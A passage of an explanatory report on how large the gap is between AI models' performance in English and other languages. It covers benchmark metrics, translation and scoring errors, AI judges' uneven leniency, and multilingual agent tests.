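If the weaker model improved until it matched the first, its gap would stay at 12 points, its relative score would rise from 76 to 87 per cent, and its error ratio would more than double. Depending on the measure used, someone could truthfully report that the gap had stayed the same, narrowed or widened.

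The error ratio is closest to what a user notices, but it becomes unreliable when a model makes few mistakes. GPT-5's ratio of 4 in Swahili comes from four wrong answers out of 250, against one in English. A second wrong answer in English would have cut the ratio to 2.

Guessing also affects the measures differently. On a test with four options per question, random guessing scores about 25 per cent. If a model guesses at random on every question it can't answer, scores of 94 and 82 per cent mean that it can answer 92 and 76 per cent of the questions. Guessing has reduced the gap from 16 points to 12, but the error ratio is 3 either way.

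### Translated and native tests

A *translated benchmark* is a test written in one language, usually English, and translated into others. The questions stay the same, so a difference in scores should come from the language. A *native benchmark* is written from the start in the language and for the region it tests. Its questions are more relevant to local users, but its scores are hard to compare across languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) gives the example of a native benchmark that tests German with driving-licence questions and French with questions on other topics. A lower score in French might only mean that the French questions were harder, and a higher one could hide a real gap.

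*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that 61 per cent of the multilingual tests published between 2021 and 2024 used no translation. But the tests that developers use most are nearly all translated from English, according to *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025).

The best-known test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including American history, accounting and law. For *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), an edition in 42 languages, 200 annotators examined 2,850 of the English questions. They judged that 28 per cent required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. The share was 68 per cent in the humanities but only 2 or 3 per cent in science, engineering and mathematics. Where the annotators named a single culture, it was Western in 86.5 per cent of cases and African in 1.1 per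 cent. Where they named a single region, it was North America or Europe in 84.9 per cent.

This subject matter can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Questions about American law are especially hard for a model to answer in Yoruba, because most text on the subject is in English and, as Gaber and colleagues found, models transfer facts poorly between languages. Including these questions makes the gap look larger, even though few Yoruba speakers would ask them. The test also leaves out Nigerian law, which a model may know badly in any language, and this makes the gap between users in Nigeria and the United States look smaller.

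How much the omission matters depends on what the user wants to know. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) ranked 29 models on machine translations of MMLU and on native tests in five Nordic and Baltic languages. It compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau between the translated MMLU ranking and the ranking on Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams was 0.89, but it was 0.51 when the native test asked about Swedish people and events.

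Strong models tend to do well on every test, so some agreement between translated and native scores is inevitable. Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the translated score helped predict the native one after accounting for a model's size and its reading comprehension in the language. It clearly did in four of seven comparisons, and the evidence was weaker in two others, including the Danish citizenship exam. It made no significant difference for the Swedish facts, perhaps partly because that was the only test without multiple-choice answers. Even close agreement on the order of models doesn't show that the translated test measures the size of a gap correctly, since all 29 models could score 20 points lower on the native test and still rank in the same order.

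Native tests may also match human judgments of models more closely than translated tests do. Wu and colleagues found that scores on a native Chinese exam correlated with human judgments at 0.68, compared with 0.47 and 0.49 for two translated versions of MMLU.

### Translation mistakes and misread answers

The mathematics results in the table above are corrected. They come from MGSM, a set of 250 school problems that professional translators translated from English into ten other languages. When Peter and colleagues first tested GPT-5 on it with a widely used scoring program, the model scored 97.6 per cent in English but only 80.0 per cent in French, well below its score in Swahili.

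More than half of this 17.6-point gap came from the way the program read numbers. In French, "2.000" can mean two thousand, but the program took the dot for a decimal point and recorded the answer as 2. A better program raised the French score by 10 points. Google's Gemma 3 27B often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali numerals, which the original program could not match to the expected answers. Fixing this was the main reason its score rose from 45.2 to 86.4 per cent.

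The translations contained mistakes too. In one problem, every second glass costs 60 per cent of the full price, but the German version applied the discount to every glass after the first. With both the questions and the scoring corrected, GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank to 1.2 points. Mistakes like these usually make the gap look larger because they affect only the other language.

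Correcting the translations may have removed part of a real gap. Whenever most strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Gemini translate it again, and repeated this or reworded the English until models could solve it. Some of the discarded wordings may have been correct but hard for models to understand. This objection doesn't apply to the improvement from reading the numbers properly. Some gaps also remained after the corrections. OpenAI's smaller open model, GPT OSS 20B, scored 81.2 per cent in Swahili against 99.6 in English.

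A few bad translations can produce much of an apparent gap between languages, because they are concentrated in the tasks that the AI fails. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a test of AI agents, translation defects explained 59 per cent of the cases where an agent passed a task in English but failed it in another language, though they affected at most about 6.4 per cent of the whole dataset.

Machine translation usually makes the gap look larger still. *MultiLoKo* reports that models' average scores were between 2 and 34 per cent lower with machine translation than with human translation. Yoruba is an exception. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on machine-translated Yoruba questions than on human-translated ones. They suspect that the models had learned much of their Yoruba from machine translations. If so, a machine-translated test understates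 the gap for people who write ordinary Yoruba.

The English originals of old tests may also appear in training data more often than their translations. A model that has memorised the English answers will score too high in English, so the measured gap will be larger than the real difference in ability.

### Puzzles made from templates

*XLGoBench* (Jain, Jyothi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these problems by generating puzzles from short templates. In one puzzle, a merchant makes a long series of deals, each multiplying the merchant's wealth by one number and adding another. The prompt lists the deals out of order, and the model has to work out the merchant's final wealth. In another, the model has to rank the players in a tournament from a list of match results. Each prompt uses about five templates, few enough for native speakers to check by hand, and a program can mark every answer.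 The researchers gave five kinds of puzzle to four models in English, Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Tamil and Telugu.

They made each puzzle gradually harder, for example by adding deals, until accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to nearly zero. They then fitted a curve of accuracy against difficulty for each language and reported the gap at its widest point:

gap = f(English, c*) − f(other language, c*)

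Here f is accuracy, and c* is the level of difficulty at which the two curves are furthest apart.

In a puzzle about using keys to move between rooms, Gemini 3 Flash scored 53 points lower in Hindi than in English, and 28 points lower in Chinese. But it showed no significant gap in any language on a version of the same puzzle with probabilities added. Gemma 4 31B had the smallest gaps on average, and the gaps were generally largest in Tamil and Telugu. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, scored 25 points higher in Chinese than in English at finding the shortest path through a network of friends. Translating templates from the worst-performing languages back into English did not significantly change the two Gemini models' scores, so awkward wording is unlikely to be the cause.

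These worst-case figures make the gap look larger than it is at most levels of difficulty. The puzzles can also understate the gap, because they require no local knowledge or good prose, and the formatting rules and other constraints stayed in English. Jain and colleagues therefore treat a gap on the puzzles as sufficient evidence of unequal ability, but they don't treat the lack of a gap as evidence of equal ability.

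The gaps appeared only at intermediate difficulty, so a fixed test that is much too easy or much too hard for a model will understate the gap in points. MGSM has become too easy. A leading model of 2022 averaged 55 per cent on it, while recent ones exceed 90. Peter and colleagues warn that harder tests might still show large differences where their own test no longer does.

### AI judges

A program can grade a number or a multiple-choice answer, but not how well a letter in Hausa reads. The popular tests mostly avoid free writing, so they miss any gap in its quality. Skorobogat and colleagues examined one model's mistakes on a translated mathematics test and a native knowledge test, and found that most came from bad reasoning or missing facts rather than from misunderstanding the question. Scores on the two tests also didn't match users' votes on LMArena, a site where people compare models'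 answers (the correlations were −0.09 and −0.26), though that comparison covered only three models in two versions each.

Researchers often use another model as a judge to grade prose cheaply in many languages. The judge may pick the worse of two answers, or score answers of equal quality higher in one language than in another.

Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, tested 22 models as judges in 25 languages, measuring how often each picked the better of two answers to a question about an image. GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7 per cent of the time in English and 80.6 per cent in Kazakh, the only language they classed as low-resource. The best open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 69.6 to 62.0 per cent, where random choice would give 50, and most other judges also did worst in Kazakh. Translation can cause part of such a fall, since weaker translation software lowered judges'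 accuracy and increased the differences between languages. Judges' mistakes can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. Random mistakes blur the difference between good and bad answers, so they tend to hide a fall in quality.

AI judges' uneven generosity across languages distorts scores more predictably. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight AI judges the same answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. Average marks on a 1-to-5 scale differed by up to half a point between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic got the highest marks, and English, Italian and French were among the lowest. The judges tended to be more generous in languages with less web text.

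A judge that is more lenient in other languages than in English makes the gap look smaller. If a fair judge would give an assistant's English answers 4.2 and its Hindi answers 3.5, a judge that adds half a point in Hindi reduces the measured gap from 0.7 to 0.2. Checking whether the judge can pick the better of two Hindi answers would not reveal this, because both answers get the extra half point. One judge that Zhou and colleagues tested picked the better answer 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark in both languages, it passed 23 per cent of the English answers and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones.

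The judges gave higher marks to texts they found harder to predict, which suggests that they score more leniently when uncertain, but this did not fully explain the differences between languages. Most of the 23 languages have plenty of text, so the study doesn't show how leniently a judge would score a language with less, such as Hausa.

Human checks give little reassurance about AI judges in smaller languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, describes a study in which an AI judge agreed very little with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. In another, judges' verdicts agreed across languages at an average of about 0.3, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) points out that how well a model writes a language does not predict how reliably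 it marks in that language, so researchers cannot simply choose a judge that writes it well.

Skorobogat and colleagues avoid this problem by having a model translate an English text into other languages and back, so the judge only has to compare two English texts. Open models scored above 88 out of 100 when the text passed through languages with plenty of written material, and below 50 when it passed through low-resource ones. Mistakes in translating back into English also lower the scores, so they probably overstate the gap in how well models write in these languages.

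### Languages and people missing from the tests

Even Global MMLU covers only 42 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. About half of the 7,000 have a written form, and only a few hundred appear in machine-readable text online. Wu and colleagues excluded English-only tests from their survey, but English was still the most common language in it, followed by other languages with plenty of text, such as Chinese, Spanish, French and German. An average over the tested languages makes the gap look smaller because it omits most of the languages in which assistants are probably worst. The omission affects a smaller share of people than of languages, because the tests cover most of the most widely spoken languages.

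Tests of AI agents often use a second model in place of a human user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared these simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Everyone used English to ask a customer-service agent built on GPT-4o to carry out tasks such as returning an order. The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. A test with a single simulated user produces one success rate for everybody, which hides this gap.

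The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than others. The researchers sorted tasks into six levels of difficulty and averaged, across the levels, the difference between the agent's success rates with real and simulated users. Among people aged 18 to 34, this error was 13.0 points for speakers of standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent's success rates with real users did not differ significantly between countries, so the simulation could be less accurate for a group even if the agent worked nearly as well for that group as for others.

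These errors are probably overstated in absolute terms. The researchers defined a task's difficulty by how often simulated users had succeeded at it in five attempts. A task that they failed five times through bad luck would look easier on any new attempt, even with the same simulated user. This affects every group, so it does not explain why the errors differ. Politeness may explain part of the difference, since simulated users said "please", "thank you" or something similar in 39 per cent of their messages, about twice as often as real people.

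## How large is the language gap on knowledge and reasoning tests?

On translated exams, the gap between English and other languages has nearly closed for the most capable models but is still wide for small ones. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of technical documentation, gives current Claude models' scores on Global MMLU, a translated edition of the 57-subject MMLU exam, as percentages of their English scores. In late November 2026, it listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5 per cent in Yoruba, a language spoken mainly in south-western Nigeria, and Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest of the four models listed, at 87.0 per cent. The table also includes two models from the page as it stood in October 2025.

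| Language | Opus 4 (2025) | Haiku 3.5 (2025) | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Hindi | 96.7% | 80.1% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 95.2% | 72.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 89.5% | 64.7% | 99.2% | 98.3% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 78.9% | 46.1% | 98.5% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

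### The cost of a cheaper model

Moving from Fable 5.2 to Haiku 5.5 lowers the relative score by 1.7 points in Spanish and 11.5 points in Yoruba, in addition to any drop in English. A Spanish speaker can therefore choose a model much as an English speaker would, while a Yoruba speaker has to pay for a better model to get close to what English speakers get. If Haiku 5.5 answered 88 per cent of questions correctly in English, it would get 23 in a hundred wrong in Yoruba, compared with 12 in English.

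The people who most need a large model may be the least able to pay for one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of Greek, focuses on models that are cheap to run, on the grounds that some language communities cannot afford larger ones.

Anthropic ran the current models at their maximum effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. Most everyday use involves less reasoning, so the gap there is probably wider. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the Chinese model Qwen3 on mathematics problems with and without reasoning, and reasoning narrowed the language gap at every model size. But reasoning costs money, as does running a larger model. When the study held computation fixed, a larger model without reasoning often had a smaller gap than a smaller model with it.

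Anthropic also left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that a model did not answer, which made up at most 1.7 per cent of the questions for any score. These omissions hardly matter for Haiku's 13-point gap in Yoruba, but they could matter for Fable's, which is only 1.5 points. If Fable failed to answer 1.7 per cent of the questions in Yoruba and none in English, counting those as mistakes would roughly double its gap.

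### Progress since 2025

Haiku 5.5 now has a higher relative score in Yoruba than Opus 4, the best model in the 2025 table, had a year earlier. The two sets of figures are only roughly comparable because Anthropic has since changed the test settings and switched from professional translations of MMLU published by OpenAI to Global MMLU. Singh and colleagues found that a new translation alone can change a Yoruba score.

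Much of the improvement is probably real, though, because scores also rose within the 2025 table, where every model answered the same translations. Sonnet 3.5 scored 64.9 per cent in Yoruba and Sonnet 4 scored 76.4. The older small models also started with very low scores. If Haiku 3.5 got 75 per cent of questions right in English, its relative score of 46.1 means it got about 35 per cent right in Yoruba, when guessing would get 25 per cent.

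Other tests from that period show a similar pattern. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) tested 36 models on a harder exam in 29 languages and found significant disparities between languages. *AfroBench* (2023, since updated) covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. General-purpose models scored much lower in these languages than in English, and they also did worse than models trained for each task. The gap with English was smaller for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two of the best closed models of 2024, so the top models already had an advantage then.

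Progress in translation has also been uneven. *M-GATE* (2026) plotted the scores of 82 model configurations against their release dates. The average for translation into or out of low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51, while the average for high-resource languages rose from 0.82 to 0.85. The gap narrowed partly because scores in high-resource languages had little room to rise. The best recent models reached about 0.74 in low-resource languages, far above the typical recent model.

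### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2's scores on professional translations of MMLU into 14 languages. The model answered 91.3 per cent of questions correctly in Spanish, 88.0 per cent in Swahili and 80.8 per cent in Yoruba. OpenAI did not give an English score, so Spanish is the best available baseline. GPT-5.2's Yoruba score was 88 per cent of its Spanish score, and it made more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba. On the same translations, Claude Opus 4's Yoruba score was about 81 per cent of its Spanish score.

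The Yoruba score had barely changed from GPT-5's 80.6 per cent, so a newer model does not always narrow the gap. These figures are a year old, and the much stronger models OpenAI has released since may do better.

Google's Gemini models took the top three places in late November 2026 on the *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, an independent ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis that uses a shortened Global MMLU. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 93.2 per cent. These scores are averages over 16 languages, including English, so a model that did 10 points worse in Yoruba than in the other 15 would lose only about 0.6 points from its average.

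### Southeast Asian languages

Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) compare all three companies on *DEEPSEA*, a set of tests in 12 Southeast Asian languages. They class Thai, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Filipino as high-resource and the other eight, including Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Javanese and Cebuano, as low-resource. Professional translators produced the test versions that did not already exist.

The table compares each model's score in English with its average in the eight low-resource languages. The maths questions are school problems from MGSM, and the science questions come from Indonesian exams. In the reading test, a model has to copy the answer to a question from a passage, and its score depends on how many words its answer shares with the correct one.

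| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Science, English | Science, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 86.5 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | 95.4 | 84.9 | 82.6 | 87.1 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.4 | 92.8 | 85.3 | 83.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 79.2 | 71.5 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
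| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 52.0 | 24.5 | 71.1 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.2 | 36.2 | 68.2 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 37.9 |

The three closed models at the top lost 4 points or less in maths and science, while the two smallest open models lost about 50 points in maths. Qwen2.5 7B solves nine in ten school problems in English but fails almost two in three in languages such as Khmer or Ilocano. Someone who tried it only in English would have no reason to expect those failures.

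The comparison is partly unfair because the closed models date from 2026 and the open ones from 2024 and 2025. The table therefore mixes the effects of size and age, and it is a poor guide to today's best open models. Size does seem to matter within one generation. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 15.6 points lower in maths in the low-resource languages than in English, while the 27-billion version scored 12.4 points lower. SEA-LION, a 27-billion-parameter model tuned for the region, did about as well as the larger Gemma.

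The science results are especially encouraging for the strongest models. Gemini scored nearly the same in every group of languages. The questions were first written in Indonesian, so the English version is also a translation, and English speakers don't have the advantage of using the original.

All the models scored lower on reading in low-resource languages, but some of the drop comes from how answers were scored. In Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Thai, models often wrote numbers in Western digits when the passage used the script's own numerals, so their answers didn't match the expected ones. GPT-5.6 Luna scored poorly even in English because it tended to paraphrase the passage instead of copying from it.

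Other mistakes come from confusing one language with another. The word *lawas* means "week" in Ilocano but "body" in Cebuano, a related Philippine language with more speakers. In several maths problems they got wrong, models read the word in its Cebuano sense and began to reason about health. This was not the main kind of error Han and colleagues found, but it shows a drawback of cross-lingual transfer, the use in one language of what a model learned in another.

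### Harder maths in smaller languages

*PluraMath* (Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 500 maths problems, ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. The problems were given in four high-resource languages and 18 less well-served ones, from Hindi to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers in Germany. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the translations.

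The score gives harder problems more weight. If a₁ to a₄ are a model's accuracy at the four levels, from easiest to hardest, then

score = (a₁ + 2a₂ + 4a₃ + 8a₄) / 15

A model that solved every problem at the easiest level and nothing else would score 6.7 per cent.

On average, models scored 2.15 points lower in the 18 languages than in the high-resource ones. The gap was 0.67 points for Greek and Polish and 4.86 for Amharic and Chuvash, a Turkic language with about a million speakers in Russia. Models generally scored higher in languages with more text and labelled data (rank correlation 0.65). GPT-5.4 was among the steadiest models, averaging 16.2 per cent in the high-resource languages and 15.7 in the others. DeepSeek-V3.2, a large open model, fell from a little over 10 per cent to 9.5, so large open models do not necessarily drop as sharply as the small ones did in the Southeast Asian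 tests.

These gaps look small partly because the scores are so low. Many models scored under 10 per cent even in high-resource languages, so a gap of 2 points is a fifth or more of the score. The scores are low mainly because the researchers cut off every answer at 2,000 tokens, often before the model had finished reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a final answer in the required form only about a quarter of the time in every language. The test therefore favours models that reason briefly, and it may understate the gap that would appear if every model could finish. It may also overstate the gap for languages whose text splits into many tokens, because the same limit allows less reasoning in them.

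Hämmerl and colleagues found that telling models to reason in English made little difference to most of them, while Han and colleagues found that it consistently helped or did no harm, especially in science. The two results are probably compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Han and colleagues compared reasoning in English with a prompt that told models to reason in the language of the question. Hämmerl and colleagues compared it with a prompt that did not specify a reasoning language, and their human reviewers found that most models often switched to English by themselves.

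### When English does not come first

So far models have scored highest in English, but that may reflect what the tests cover. MMLU requires knowledge that people have mostly written down in English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) used questions that need no outside knowledge. In one item, the test-taker reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy.

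Linguists adapted 40 such items into 11 other languages. GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each item repeatedly, as did 480 people (40 native speakers of each of the 12 languages). The table gives the estimated percentage of correct answers in seven of the languages.

| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
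| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. For Grok-3, English was one of the top five languages, which did not differ significantly from each other. People did better than the models in every language, except that GPT-4o matched them in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 matched them in Italian.

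Scores did not simply decline with distance from English. GPT-4o scored 10 points higher in Catalan, which has about 4 million native speakers, than in English. In Japanese, all three models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Japanese has a large presence online, so a lack of text does not explain these scores. The Japanese sentences were not unusually hard either, since Japanese readers did better than any other group.

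All three models did better in languages whose vocabulary is closer to Spanish. Closeness to English had a weaker effect, and GPT-4o did worse in languages closer to English. A small language may therefore benefit from being related to large ones, as Catalan is to Spanish and Italian, even if it has little text of its own. The number of speakers mattered more for languages in non-Latin scripts. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others, but they did not test this.

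The evidence for the role of Spanish is weaker than the thousands of answers in the statistical analysis suggest, because they came from only 12 languages, three of them closely related (Spanish, Catalan and Italian). A quirk of how these three form the passive could produce the same pattern. The items also test only one narrow kind of sentence, and the instruction to answer in one word kept the models from reasoning first. Current models that reason before answering might get nearly all the items right in every language.

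Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that models always perform best in English. It also shows that asking a question again may not help. Grok-3 answered repeated questions more consistently than people did in nine of the 12 languages, including Japanese, where about four in ten of its answers were wrong.

### What multiple-choice scores leave out

A model that scores 98.5 per cent of its English result on a Yoruba exam can choose the right options almost as well as in English, but it may not be able to explain its answers in good Yoruba, and it may not have reasoned in Yoruba. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* found that existing Greek tests cannot distinguish a model that reasons in Greek from one that plans in English and translates at the end. The difference doesn't matter to some users, but a student who wants to follow each step of a proof needs the steps in Greek.

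The same study trained three families of models to reason in Greek and concluded that accuracy on a translated test was almost no guide to whether the training had worked. Random variation between training runs hid the differences in score, the format of the answers distorted them, and some test questions had leaked into the training data undetected by the usual checks. These problems matter most for small changes in score, so they do not cast doubt on a rise as large as Haiku's in Yoruba, but a difference of a point or two between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

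Translated exams also measure little local knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers two tests that measure more of it. MILU contains culturally grounded questions in ten Indian languages and English, and INCLUDE draws on regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. But Anthropic reports an average for each test. Its table of relative scores by language covers 15 languages, not including Hausa.

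The gap between languages is also larger when models follow instructions than when they choose an option. *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six open models on both kinds of task in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, and measured the difference between each model's best and worst language. The difference was larger on instruction-following for all six. For Qwen3 8B it was 38 points, compared with 20 on the translated MMLU, and for Aya Expanse 32B it was 28 compared with 15. Lucky guesses on MMLU account for some of this. These models are small and old, but *OmnilingualGAIA2* found that the strongest current models, tested as AI agents, also do worse at carrying out tasks outside English.

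## Does the language gap grow when the assistant has to act, write or give advice?

The language gap is wider when a model carries out a task than when it picks an answer on an exam. An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, using tools such as a calendar or a web browser, and a mistake at any step can ruin the result. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time in English and 98 per cent of the time in Hindi. It then completes about 82 per cent of 20-step tasks in English (0.99²⁰) and 67 per cent in Hindi (0.98²⁰), so a 1-point gap per step becomes a 15-point gap per task. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the gap may not grow this fast.

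*OmnilingualGAIA2*, which Meta published in August 2026, measures the gap on a simulated phone that holds an invented owner's emails, contacts and appointments. The owner gives the agent tasks such as deleting a contact or listing the cities the owner booked a cab to this month. The 640 tasks are split equally among searching, carrying out a series of actions, adapting to changes and handling ambiguous requests. A model translated the tasks and the phone's contents into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Mandarin Chinese and Japanese. A program compared each agent's actions with a list of correct ones, and an AI judge checked any free text.

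The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
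| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

All ten languages have plenty of text, and strong models do nearly as well in them as in English on translated exams. On the phone tasks, with a single attempt, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 90 per cent as often in Spanish as in English, and about 75 per cent as often in Hindi.

Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the gap grew from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 12.7 for the largest, mostly because the largest did better in every language. Its relative score was about 60 per cent, slightly above the smallest model's 55.

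### One attempt or several

The size of an agent's gap depends on how many attempts it gets and how many of them have to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance that at least one of three succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)³

chance that all three succeed = p³

The table applies these formulas to an invented agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in another language. The last column gives the measured gaps for Claude Opus 4.7.

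| What counts as success | English | Other language | Gap | Claude Opus 4.7's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single attempt | 80.0 | 70.0 | 10.0 | 14.0 |
| At least one of three | 99.2 | 97.3 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
| All three | 51.2 | 34.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |

Claude's results follow the same pattern. Outside English it could still do many of the tasks, but less reliably. A second and third try cut the gap to 9.1 points, but would have cut it to about 5 if the attempts had been independent, so there were some tasks it could not do however often it tried.

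Unlike Claude, most of the other six agents failed the same tasks every time. Averaged over the four kinds of task, GPT-5.4's gap was nearly 10 points on all three measures, and Gemini's was slightly larger with three attempts (8.8) than with one (7.7). If a Turkish speaker's request fails, asking again should therefore help somewhat with Claude but much less with GPT-5.4.

The right measure also depends on the task. Someone who wants a draft can ask for three and keep the best, but an agent that deletes emails or pays bills has to work every time, and for that kind of task Claude's gap is 17.5 points.

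### Bad agents or bad translations?

Some of the gap comes from the test itself. *OmnilingualGAIA2* used AI to sort Claude's failures by cause, and human reviewers agreed with 91 per cent of a sample of 140 verdicts. The paper attributes 55 per cent of the gap to Claude's own errors, 35 per cent to faulty translation and 10 per cent to a checker that rejected correct work. Claude's errors would therefore account for about 8 points of the 14-point gap on a single attempt.

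Most of the tasks that Claude could do in English but never completed in the other language failed because of bad translation. Among tasks it completed on some attempts but not others, translation caused only 12 per cent of the failures. A badly translated task tends to fail every time, whereas an agent's own mistakes vary from one attempt to the next.

The two causes are not always easy to tell apart. In one task, the phone's owner asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" does not match the two entries, and Claude asked which one to delete. Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and do not require a plural, so the translated request can mean one contact or several, and Claude deleted both. The researchers count this as a translation fault, but a Chinese speaker might well phrase the request this way, and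 an agent that serves Chinese speakers ought to check before it deletes anything.

Other errors have the opposite effect. The program failed any agent that took more actions than the reference list contained, even if the extra steps only corrected the agent's own mistake and left the phone in the right state. The analysis counts these harmless steps as the agent's errors.

The agents did no worse outside English on checks of quantities or categories. Nearly all the extra failures came from taking the wrong number of actions or sending an unsatisfactory reply. On tasks where Claude did worse than in English, it made 11 fewer tool calls on average, which suggests it often stopped too early. GPT-5.4 made about a fifth more calls outside English, but the extra calls had little connection with whether it succeeded.

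Careless translation can distort a test much more than this. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026) checked and revised existing machine translations of an agent test into Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Brazilian Portuguese for *GAIA-v2-LILT*. In the best case, success rates then rose to within about 3 per cent of the English rate, but large gaps remained in many other cases. The average improvement was 20.7 points, according to *The Frontier of Multilingual LLM Performance*, a results page from LILT, the translation company where the three researchers work. LILT attributes the whole improvement to measurement error. But the revision also adapted tasks to local culture and adjusted their difficulty, which may have made some easier.

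### Agents in smaller languages

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models in 23 languages on 699 tasks, including food delivery, travel planning and customer service. Its low-resource languages are Belarusian, Eastern Punjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Burmese, Lao, Tamil and Telugu. On a single attempt, the models completed 45 to 51 per cent of tasks in high-resource languages and 36 to 45 per cent in low-resource ones. The gap was 6.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, 8.5 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 9.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

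When all three attempts had to succeed, these gaps shrank to between 4 and 7 points, whereas the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the phone tasks widened. This does not mean that the models were more consistent in Khmer. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, all three succeed with probability p³. Below about 58 per cent, p³ changes more slowly than p, so requiring three successes widens a small gap only when success rates are above that level. The loss as a proportion of the high-resource score was about the same on both measures.

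The translations were rated slightly worse in the low-resource languages (3.9 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the high-resource ones), so part of the gap may again come from the test. That comparison is shaky, though, because human experts rated the high-resource translations and GPT-5.6 Sol rated the low-resource ones.

Agents also cost more to run in these languages. On tasks such as ordering food, they processed between 1.7 and 2.1 times as many input tokens as in English, in about the same number of turns. If an agent uses twice as many tokens and completes 45 per cent of tasks instead of 51, it uses about 2.3 times as many tokens per completed task. Shopping also took more turns, up to 1.7 times as many as in English. Kuang and colleagues suspect that agents had to repeat searches when their wording did not match the translated product catalogue.

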